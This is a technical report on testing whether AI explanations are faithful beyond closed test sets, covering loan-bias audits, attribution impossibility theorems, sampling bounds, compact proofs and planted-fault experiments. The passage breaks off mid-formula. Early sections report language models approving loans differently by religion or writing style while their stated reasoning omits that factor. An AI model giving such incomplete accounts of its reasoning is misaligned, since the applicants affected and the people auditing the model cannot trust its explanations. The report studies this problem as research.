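# Evaluating whether AI explanations are faithful beyond closed test sets

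## What faithfulness is and what a closed test set leaves out

An explanation of an AI model's behaviour is faithful if it accurately describes what causes that behaviour. People use explanations to contest decisions, find errors in a model and judge how far to rely on it. Most tests of faithfulness use inputs and faults that the tester chose beforehand, but people who rely on explanations encounter others that nobody listed.

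*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) put Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 language model from Anthropic, in the role of a loan officer and gave it pairs of applications with the same finances. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model refused one application because of the applicant's debt relative to income, a sensible reason for a lender to give. It approved the other, writing that good credit outweighed the same debt. Neither answer gave religion as a factor.

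One flipped pair could be chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues ran the comparison over 2,500 synthetic applications and counted the flips in each direction. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often (p ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷), and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. A shift that small doesn't establish whether religion affected the decision on any one applicant, but it does show that the stated reasons omitted a factor that affected decisions across the set.

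A US creditor that turns down an application must state its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) interpret this as a legal demand for faithfulness. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on how the duty applies to complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty still stands.

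### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. The loan model's remarks about debt were highly plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending together with an explanation of it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the judge takes it for the model's real reasoning and the decision has legal consequences. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, warn more generally that users can accept a misleading explanation without noticing.

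An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's output. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

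It is also hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture "bird" and a heat map of influential pixels highlights the background. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of tests for explanations, that a viewer cannot tell whether the classifier relied on the background or the method that drew the map got it wrong.

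Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so on some inputs it will deviate from what the model does. Every method eventually fails a strict standard, and they call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They would rather identify the models, tasks, and regions of the input space for which a method is faithful enough to use.

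### Kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one for credit refusals, which Shanklin and colleagues describe. The method starts with the profile of an approved applicant and switches factors such as credit history to the refused applicant's values, in every possible order. It then averages the change in score that each factor causes, and the factors with the largest averages become the stated reasons.

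A *surrogate model* is a simpler model built to imitate the original so that people can read it instead, such as a short decision tree that reproduces most of a lender's decisions. Some surrogates imitate the original only near a single input. LIME, a widely used method, fits a surrogate of this kind and reports its weights, so its output is also a feature attribution.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change that would have altered the result, such as a debt ratio a few points lower. Testers apply the same idea when they change an input to see whether the model's output changes. The changed version is a *counterfactual input*, such as the loan application with the added sentence on religion.

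Other explanations start from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers look for patterns in these activations that match a human concept and estimate how much each pattern contributes to the output. Dembinsky and colleagues call explanations of this kind concept explanations.

Free-text explanations are justifications in ordinary language, written by the model itself or by another model. They are easy to read because they are not restricted to words in the input. If the model that writes them learned from human-written explanations, as in a case that Jacovi and Goldberg discuss, the explanations are mainly plausible, and nothing guarantees that they are faithful.

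A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a language model writes out before or alongside its answer. The loan model's remarks about debt are an example. There is more reason to expect a chain of thought to be faithful than a justification written afterwards, because the model may need it to reach the answer. But as Arcuschin and colleagues note, a chain of thought can be necessary for solving a task and still omit some of the information the model used.

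### Why there is usually no answer key

Researchers can test an image classifier by comparing its labels with the correct ones. To test an explanation the same way, they would need a correct account of how the model reached its output, but people ask for explanations because they lack that account. Jacovi and Goldberg say of human judges that "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this the paradox of explanation evaluation. Researchers have several methods for working around it, all with drawbacks.

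The most popular way to test faithfulness uses datasets that come with an answer, either because people marked the parts of each input that ought to matter or because researchers generated the data artificially. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 publications that propose tests of this kind, more than for any other kind. The weakness is in the human markings, which record what a person would have relied on, so the score tends to measure plausibility instead of faithfulness. If a lender's model refuses people for a bad reason and an explanation correctly identifies that reason, the explanation gets a low score, even though this is when people most need a faithful explanation.

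Another approach, which doesn't rely on human opinion, is to delete the features that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. But an application with half its fields blank is unlike anything the model normally receives, and the output may change for that reason alone. The test itself has created a *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs used for testing and those found in actual use.

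Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR, which retrains the model on the altered inputs and treats a large loss of accuracy as a sign of a good explanation. By this test, many popular methods looked no better than random deletion. Cai and colleagues trace much of that result to the procedure. ROAR deletes the features with the highest positive scores and leaves the strongly negative ones in place. The retrained model can learn from these, since they often carry a lot of information about the right answer. When Cai and colleagues instead deleted 90% of the features by absolute size in one demonstration, accuracy fell to 6% below the level for random deletion. The negative finding was therefore at least partly an artefact. Even a repaired version has a drawback for users, because the retrained model is not the one whose decision they wanted explained.

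A tester can also create an answer key by deliberately training a flaw, called a *planted fault*, into a model. The key is genuine, but it covers only the flaw that the tester thought to plant.

### What a closed test set fixes

A *closed test set* is an evaluation for which the tester fixes the inputs, the list of faults and the scoring rule in advance. There are good reasons to do so: others can repeat the test, and two methods face the same questions. What it leaves out is partly a matter of *coverage*, the share of the relevant inputs or faults that an evaluation reaches. (Dembinsky and colleagues use "coverage" differently, for whether a method returns an explanation for every case.)

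If faithfulness varies across the input space, as Jacovi and Goldberg expect, a good score on a fixed set of loan applications is evidence only about similar applications. Scores can also mislead when the inputs are familiar. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, examined standard tests on tabular data in which a language model reads an explanation and predicts what the explained model will do. These datasets pose well-known yes-or-no questions, so the language model can often predict correctly from general knowledge of the task. A high score therefore need not mean that the explanation conveyed anything about the particular model being explained.

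A test built on a fixed list of faults cannot find faults that are not on the list. An auditor who checks a loan model for bias by gender, race and religion will not learn whether it is also biased by writing style. Arcuschin and colleagues instead had a language model draw up the list from a sample of 30 inputs per task, then tested each suggestion on hundreds or thousands of cases. They found that two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved formally worded loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones, without citing tone as a reason. Earlier hand-made audits had not covered this bias. The procedure still works from a list, however, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect a bias the language model does not propose. Because the number of missed biases is unknown, nobody can calculate what share of all biases the procedure covers.

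The scoring rule looks like the most innocent of these choices. Two common rules show why it isn't. Both apply to explanations that pick out part of a text as the reason for an output, and both start from the score *s* that the model gives to that output:

- sufficiency = *s*(whole text) − *s*(only the chosen part), where lower is better;
- comprehensiveness = *s*(whole text) − *s*(text without the chosen part), where higher is better.

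In an invented example, a model scores refusal at 0.90 for an application that mentions high debt, missed payments and low income. Debt and missed payments have much the same effect on the score, so either can substitute for the other, while low income has a separate effect. One explanation gives debt as the reason, and another gives income.

| Reason named | Score with only that fact | Sufficiency | Score without that fact | Comprehensiveness |
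|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Low income | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The explanation that names debt scores higher on sufficiency, because debt alone is nearly enough to produce the refusal. The explanation that names income scores higher on comprehensiveness, because the missed payments still lead to a refusal when debt is removed. If a test set used only one of these rules, its results would rank one explanation above the other without showing that the other rule reverses the ranking.

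Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between these two rules, and between each of them and a third, infidelity, which checks how closely attribution scores predict the change in output when the input changes. They also express eight rules in a common mathematical form. The rules differ in how they interpret an explanation's claim about the model, which altered inputs they compare, and how they combine the results. On this reading, better measurement would not remove the disagreement. Somebody has to decide whether the explanation is supposed to mean that debt was enough for a refusal or that the refusal depended on debt, which are different claims.

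Bove and colleagues recommend that developers check faithfulness before anything else, which seems right. They also describe the check as a purely technical task that needs no users, but an example from credit law suggests otherwise. The official interpretation of Regulation B gives two example methods for finding the principal reasons for denying credit. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other compares the applicant with all applicants. The two methods can pick out different factors, and which method to use depends on what the notice to the applicant is for.

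Dembinsky and colleagues screened 866 publications in full and kept 362 that introduced a measure for evaluating explanations or a variant of one. They sorted the measures into 41 groups, 18 of which aim directly at faithfulness, which they call fidelity. Few of the measures come with a threshold for what counts as good, and the reviewers did not test which measures agree with each other. Twenty-five groups apply to feature attributions, but the literature directly supports only two for natural-language explanations, the kind a chatbot user is most likely to read. The search ended in January 2025, so the review does not cover newer tests of language models' reasoning.

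### Three meanings of "open-world"

In this report, an *open-world evaluation of explanations* can include inputs and faults that the tester did not list beforehand. Others use "open-world" differently. Kim and colleagues apply it to a benchmark built on Crafter, a game in which a player can pursue many different goals, but the benchmark's questions cover a fixed set of 41 scenarios. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, use it for long, messy real-world tasks, such as publishing an app in Apple's App Store. These tasks test what an AI system can do rather than whether its behaviour can be explained faithfully.

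A test can be incomplete even if it isn't limited to a closed set of examples. Jacovi and Goldberg point out this problem in a common check, which expects similar inputs with similar outputs to receive similar explanations. A single pair that breaks this pattern counts against a method, but showing that no such pair exists would require checking a very large number of examples, or even the entire input space.

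## Mathematical limits on what a finite test can show

Nobody can run a loan model on every possible application, since even ten fields with ten possible values each allow ten billion. A tester therefore checks some inputs and draws conclusions about the rest. How far those conclusions extend depends on the kind of explanation, the number of tests and, most of all, where the test inputs came from.

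### Attributions and nearby inputs

A refused applicant may ask whether a slightly higher income would have helped. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined whether a feature attribution can answer questions of this kind. Their theorem covers methods that compare the input with a baseline, such as the training data or an input with every feature at zero, and that have two properties:

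- A method is *complete* if the scores of all the features add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output on the baseline.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used attribution methods, have both properties, and people often regard them as more reliable for that reason.

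The problem appears when we compare two single-feature models, *f*(*t*) = *t* and *g*(*t*) = 3*t* − 2*t*², using 0 as the baseline and 1 as the input.

| Input *t* | *f*(*t*) | *g*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 1 (input explained) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.88 |

Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But near 1, *f* rises and *g* falls. If *t* is income and the output is an approval score, a small pay rise raises the applicant's score under *f* and lowers it under *g*. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model made the decision.

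The general theorem concerns a user who must choose between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near an input, such as "rising" and "falling", from the attribution alone. Specificity is the lowest probability, across all models that fit the first description, that the user chooses correctly. Sensitivity is the same for the second description. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

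If a rule correctly identifies every rising model at least 90% of the time, it correctly identifies some falling models at most 10% of the time. The user could do as well by ignoring the attribution and answering "rising" 90% of the time.

To prove this for one feature and a single baseline point, you can choose any behaviour near the input, set the model's value at the baseline to produce any score, and join the two parts with a straight line. The score depends on the baseline, but the answer to the question depends on the model's behaviour near the input, so the score doesn't constrain the answer. The proof needs a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input and a class of models that includes functions built this way. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

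The Wells Fargo method for explaining credit refusals is also complete and linear, with an approved applicant as its baseline. Its scores account for the whole difference in the model's output between the refused applicant and the approved one. Without further knowledge of the model, they don't show whether slightly less debt would have helped the refused applicant.

A worst-case theorem does not establish how often trained models behave like *g*. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the output's change and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods that look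 only at the neighbourhood of the input, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. The failure therefore also occurs in models trained on standard datasets, though the experiments cover only two questions and a simple rule for interpreting the scores.

They also give an average-case result for curves of the form *at*ⁿ − *t*, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They claim that at *t* = 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the curves. Their stated condition on the baseline is too weak to guarantee this. With *n* = 2 and a single baseline point at 0.8, the condition holds, but the signs differ for only about 2% of curves. The claim does hold for baselines that average zero, so how often an attribution misleads depends heavily on the baseline.

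Extra knowledge of the model can also remove the theorem's limit. If a lender builds a model whose score can never fall as income rises, *g* is impossible and the applicant's question has an answer. For a purely linear model, the attributions are enough to answer it. A user who only wants to know how the gap from the baseline divides among the features is asking a different question, and completeness helps answer that one.

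As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and answering it by running the model on changed inputs. If each random change has probability *p* of exposing an effect, *n* changes all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. In their example, a user wants to know whether ten pixels that may contain a watermark affect an image classifier. About 20,000 runs detect an effect of more than 1% with over 90% probability and no false alarms. This result assumes a known limit on how quickly the output can change, since otherwise the runs could miss an effect confined to a very narrow range of inputs. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the number of features.

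### What a run without failures shows

The same formula gives the most a tester can conclude from a test with no failures. Suppose a tester draws 300 loan applications at random, checks the explanation of each against the model and finds no failures. If explanations failed on 1% of applications, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 4.9%. The tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence.

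If all *n* tests pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. It is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 300 applications come from 30 templates with ten variants each, and the variants of a template always pass or fail together. The tester has in effect run 30 tests, and the limit rises to 9.5%. The tester must also recognise a failure, which is difficult without an answer key. If the 300 tests are independent but the check catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to about 2%.

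Choosing which method to report after seeing the test results also weakens the evidence. Suppose a developer tests 20 explanation methods, each on a fresh sample of 300 inputs, and every method fails on 1% of inputs. The probability that at least one method has no failures in its sample is about 63%. If the developer reports only that method, its result is not good evidence of a failure rate below 1%.

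Even a perfectly run test sets a limit on the error rate only for the distribution that its inputs came from. Suppose the explanations are wrong for every member of a group that makes up 1% of applicants. A random sample of 300 applications has about a 5% chance of including nobody from the group. If the lender then opens a branch where the group makes up 20% of applicants, one explanation in five will be wrong there, and the earlier limit of 1% will not apply.

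### Estimating failures of unseen types

When testers do find failures, they can use their records to estimate the probability that the next failure will be of a type they haven't seen. Alan Turing devised the method, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose testers have recorded 200 failures of an explanation method and sorted them into types, and 30 of those types appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate is then 30/200, or 15%.

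To see why, we can remove one of the 200 failures from the record and treat it as the next to arrive. Its type will be missing from the other 199 only if that type appears once in the full record, which is true for 30 of the 200 failures.

The result estimates what share of further failures, rather than of all inputs, will be of unseen types. If explanations fail on 2% of inputs, unseen types account for about 0.3% of inputs. The estimate does not give the number of unseen types, which could be two or two thousand.

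The estimate works only if the failures are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Testers who follow up promising leads break this assumption, because one discovery makes similar ones more likely. Testers must also sort failures into types consistently, regardless of how often each type has appeared. If broader categories left only five types that appeared once, the estimate would fall to 2.5% without any change in the model.

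Some failures have no chance of being recorded, such as the biases that the language model in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan audit would never propose. Good-Turing estimation cannot reveal these, however many other failures the testers record, because it estimates only what the test procedure would find if it continued. That may be much less than everything wrong with the explanations.

### Errors outside the test distribution

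*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that when an explanation is a surrogate model simpler than the model it imitates, the two must disagree on at least one input. The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. If the surrogate agreed with the model on every input, the surrogate's shortest program would also compute the model, so the model could not be more complex than the surrogate.

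This argument is sound, though it follows almost directly from the definition of complexity. It doesn't show where the surrogate and the model disagree, or how often. Rao also claims that a simpler surrogate must have an average error above zero on any distribution of inputs. This stronger claim is false. For example, a model might refuse every application a lender will ever receive and answer all other inputs according to a long random table. A surrogate that refuses everything is far simpler than this model, but its error on the applications the lender receives is zero. It is wrong only on inputs outside that distribution, so no test drawn from real applications could find its errors.

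The mistake is in the step where Rao replaces the model with a simpler one that agrees with it on the distribution. Rao argues that the simpler model plus a correction for the remaining inputs would describe the original model more briefly than is possible. But the correction would have to contain the random table, so it could be as long as the original model.

Rao makes another mistaken claim about random yes-or-no functions, which have no pattern to summarise. Rao states that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation that stores nine-tenths of the table and guesses the rest is wrong on only about 5%. The proof adds up the probabilities that each short explanation happens to succeed, and the sum is small only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

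These errors matter because Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The sound part of the theory rules out a simple surrogate that is right on every conceivable input, but it does not rule out one that is right on every input people actually submit. Even perfect agreement on outputs would not show that a surrogate is faithful, since two programs can reach the same answers by different steps.

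Errors on rare inputs become more serious when a change in use makes those inputs common. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a theorem about this. It compares a model built from an explanation with the true model, using three quantities:

- ε₀ is the most by which their average losses differ on the original distribution;
- δ is the least average extra loss of the explanation-based model in some region *A* where it goes wrong;
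- λ is the share of inputs in a new distribution that come from *A* alone, while the rest come from the original distribution.

On the new distribution, the explanation-based model's extra loss is at least λδ − ε₀, because the inputs from *A* contribute at least λδ and the other inputs can offset this by at most ε₀.

If each wrong explanation at the lender's new branch counts as a loss of 1, then δ = 1 and ε₀ = 0.01. Raising the group's share from 1% to 20% requires a λ of about 0.19. The theorem then guarantees an extra loss of at least 0.18, close to the actual value of 0.20.

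Li uses "true model" to mean the real relationships in the data, so "fidelity" in that paper means faithfulness to those relationships, not to the model being explained. The algebra still works if the explained model replaces the true one, as in the branch example. In Li's demonstration, several models learned credit scores computed from a known formula, and SHAP gave each model somewhat different importance values. Li presents these differences as a weakness of relying on a single explanation. But the models themselves differ, so explanations faithful to each one may differ too.

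The theorem applies only if region *A* exists and has some probability under the original distribution, so it does not cover errors on inputs that never occurred there, such as those in the random table. A small shift can add only a small share of wrong explanations, although Li writes that "a small shift suffices" to make an explanation go wrong. If 2% of the inputs move into *A*, the share of wrong explanations rises by at most two percentage points. Li's remedy combines many explanations into one, and the theorem also applies to the combined explanation if it has a region of its own where it goes wrong.

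### Average error and error on matching cases

An average can also hide errors among the cases that an explanation seems to describe. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the example of a loan applicant whose approval is explained by an income of at least 65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%. A reader will probably infer that most other applicants who meet both conditions are also approved. *Relevance error* is the share of these applicants whom the model rejects. *Fidelity error*, the more common measure for surrogates, is the average error over all inputs in the sample, whether or not they meet the conditions.

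Koriche and colleagues prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error,

where *k* is the number of features in the explanation and σ controls how tightly the sampled inputs cluster around the one being explained. Errors on matching inputs are part of the total error. Dividing the total by the probability of a match therefore gives the highest value that the relevance error could have. Each feature keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), and multiplying these probabilities gives the formula.

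With five features and a fidelity error of 1%, the limits are:

| σ | Probability that a feature keeps its value | Multiplier | Highest possible relevance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 | 32% |
| 1 | 73% | 4.8 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 95% | 1.3 | 1.3% |

At σ = 0, the sample covers all inputs equally and few of them match the explanation, so a good average is weak evidence about those that do. The bound also requires the surrogate to reproduce the model's exact output on the input being explained, which LIME doesn't guarantee.

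The relationship holds in only one direction, because a surrogate that describes the matching cases well but does badly everywhere else has a low relevance error and a high fidelity error. In experiments by Koriche and colleagues, LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, while their own methods consistently had the lower relevance error. Which method scores better can therefore depend on the measure, as it can with sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

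Koriche and colleagues also prove that finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is computationally intractable for neural networks in general, so their methods minimise fidelity error on a sample instead. With 100 features and up to five allowed in the explanation, their theory requires about 2.9 million samples to estimate fidelity error to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. One reason this is so much more than 300 is that the guarantee covers every candidate explanation at once, which protects against picking one that scored well by chance. Even with that many samples, the multiplier applies to the 0.1 margin, so at σ = 1 a measured fidelity error of zero would still allow a relevance error of up to 48%. They stress that these figures are conservative and that much smaller samples are enough in practice.

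A tester with a finished explanation can estimate its relevance error by sampling only inputs that match it and counting how often the decision differs from the one explained. If 300 matching applicants all get the same decision, the rule of three puts the relevance error below about 1% with 95% confidence, for the distribution sampled. Anchors, an explanation method from 2018, uses sampling to estimate how often the model's decision stays the same when an explanation's conditions hold.

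### Proofs that cover every input

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of how a network works internally to prove a minimum accuracy over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all, and the average accuracy across them was 99.92%.

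The network's weights reveal a simple mechanism. The network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1, and it copies the numbers it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can use these facts to replace millions of runs with far fewer calculations. For example, the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on a set of related sequences with at most three different numbers each. The proof assumes the worst case for any part of the network's behaviour that the explanation leaves out.

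Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Three of them show the trade-off between the length of a proof, measured by the number of calculations it needs, and the accuracy it guarantees:

| Strategy | Approximate calculations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Analyse the network's separate pathways | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use the full description of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

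The middle strategy needs about four million times fewer calculations than running every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proofs give much weaker guarantees. Without one of the techniques that tighten the bound, the guarantee in the last row drops from 70.2% to 34.9%, and some variants guarantee almost nothing.

The guarantee is also a measure of faithfulness. Some of the short proofs replace part of the network with a simplified version. Among proofs of the same kind and length, the guarantee tended to be higher when the simplification was closer to the network's actual weights, though the correlation was only moderate. The measure doesn't rely on a tester to choose which inputs or faults to check. If an explanation omits something that could affect the answer, the worst-case assumption lowers the guarantee.

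Sampling takes much less computation to estimate overall accuracy. On the same task, 300 random tests without an error would show with 95% confidence that accuracy is above about 99%, whereas the shortest proof in the table guarantees only 70.2%. But the proof has no sampling error. The middle strategy also certifies individual sequences, and the network's answer to a certified sequence remains correct however common that sequence becomes. Reweighting the inputs as Li describes therefore cannot expose errors among the certified ones.

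It is unclear whether such proofs can work for large models. Gross and colleagues tried approximating several matrices in the network separately and assuming their small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Their networks had a single layer and no MLP, a component that makes up a large part of most language models.

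*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later extended the approach to other small networks, which add numbers with wrap-around, as on a clock face. Earlier studies had described what the MLP layer in these networks computes without showing how. The paper explains the layer as approximating an integral and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that learn to combine the elements of a finite group, such as the possible rearrangements of four objects. Previous researchers had disagreed about the algorithm these networks use. When the paper turned the competing explanations into proofs, its own new explanation gave higher accuracy guarantees with shorter proofs. Like picking the largest of four numbers, these tasks have a finite set of inputs and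 an exact right answer for each, unlike a lender's task of assessing free-text applications.

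## Experiments that plant a fault and ask whether explanations reveal it

For models too large for compact proofs, researchers can plant a fault, hide it from whoever will use the explanations, and count how often that user finds it. The user may be a person, a statistical test or another AI model.

The score depends on both the explanation and its reader. Readers miss the fault if they can't understand a faithful explanation, and they can find it using an unfaithful one that happens to point to the right part of the input.

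### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would alert someone to a spurious signal they didn't know a model relied on. For example, an engineer might receive a model that grades knee arthritis from X-rays, without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag that appears in some of the images.

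They trained image classifiers for three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, grading knee arthritis on a five-point scale, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They altered the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty, by adding a text tag, adding vertical stripes or blurring the background. This alteration identifies the class in the training data but has nothing to do with bones or dogs.

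To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. The *spurious score* is the probability that the model then switches to the class associated with the signal. They counted models with a score above 0.85 as faulty, and models with scores below 0.1 for every signal and class as clean. Without this check, the evaluation could penalize an explanation for not showing a shortcut that the model never learned.

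Adebayo and colleagues tested three types of explanation:

- Feature attributions, in the form of heat maps from four methods.
- Concept activation, using a method called TCAV. The user collects images that share a concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag, and TCAV estimates how sensitive the model's score for a class is to that concept.
- Training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced the model's result on a given image.

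They scored the heat maps with an index of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. Each measure compares two maps:

| Measure | Heat map from | Compared with | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty model, image with the signal | An ideal map that highlights only the signal | Low |
| Cause for concern | Faulty model, image without the signal | Clean model, same image | High |
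| False alarm | Clean model, image with the signal | Faulty model, same image | High |

The cause-for-concern measure represents the situation of an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag. The engineer wouldn't look for images that contain it, so a warning would have to come from ordinary images.

The results for the bone-age task were:

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
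|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

When the image contained the tag, the faulty models' heat maps highlighted it fairly well. They did much worse on the blur, with known-signal scores between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks. Another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on bone-age images, so it is uncertain how poorly the heat maps did on the blur.

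The heat maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared the clean models' maps with the ideal map for a faulty model, and for the tag the similarity was between 0.41 and 0.81. The maps tended to highlight the tag even when the model ignored it. Guided Backprop had the best known-signal scores for the tag but also some of the worst false-alarm scores. Earlier research had found that similar methods produce much the same picture whatever the network's upper layers have learned. Such a method will highlight a conspicuous tag in any model, so its high known-signal score is poor evidence of faithfulness.

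The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps gave no sign of the tag when the image didn't contain it. A high score would support that conclusion, but three of the four methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42 across the tasks. On their scale, this means the maps from faulty and clean models looked rather different. We can't tell whether that difference was a warning without knowing how much the maps of two clean models differ.

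When the user tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, concept activation detected all but the blur. When the user tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, a statistical test could not tell the faulty models from the clean ones. Concept activation did raise fewer false alarms. An automated variant, which treats segments of images as candidate concepts, isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

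Training-point ranking likewise depended on choosing the right image to explain. When the X-ray had a tag, the ranking for a faulty model included more tagged training images. But a common check for a healthy model is whether the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the image being explained. The faulty models did better on this check, so an engineer who relied on it would have gained confidence in a bad model.

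Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had received a warning about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | No warning, clean model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, clean model | Warning, faulty model |
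|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, none of the explanations led them to reject the faulty model. Heat maps and concept activation may have raised some doubt, since the median rating fell from 4 to 3. The faulty model's median rating was below the midpoint only among people who had both a warning and concept activation. The medians are noisy, though, because people who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the clean one.

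The best-supported conclusion is that these explanations can help users confirm a suspicion they already have about a visible signal, provided they pick images that contain the signal. The explanations were much less helpful for forming the suspicion.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the explanations might contain evidence of a fault that both the measures and the people had missed. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a faulty or a clean model.

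For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The images were simple computer-generated shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image.

The method has a basis in information theory. With equal numbers of faulty and clean models, the best possible classifier has an average loss, measured in bits, of

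loss = 1 − *D*,

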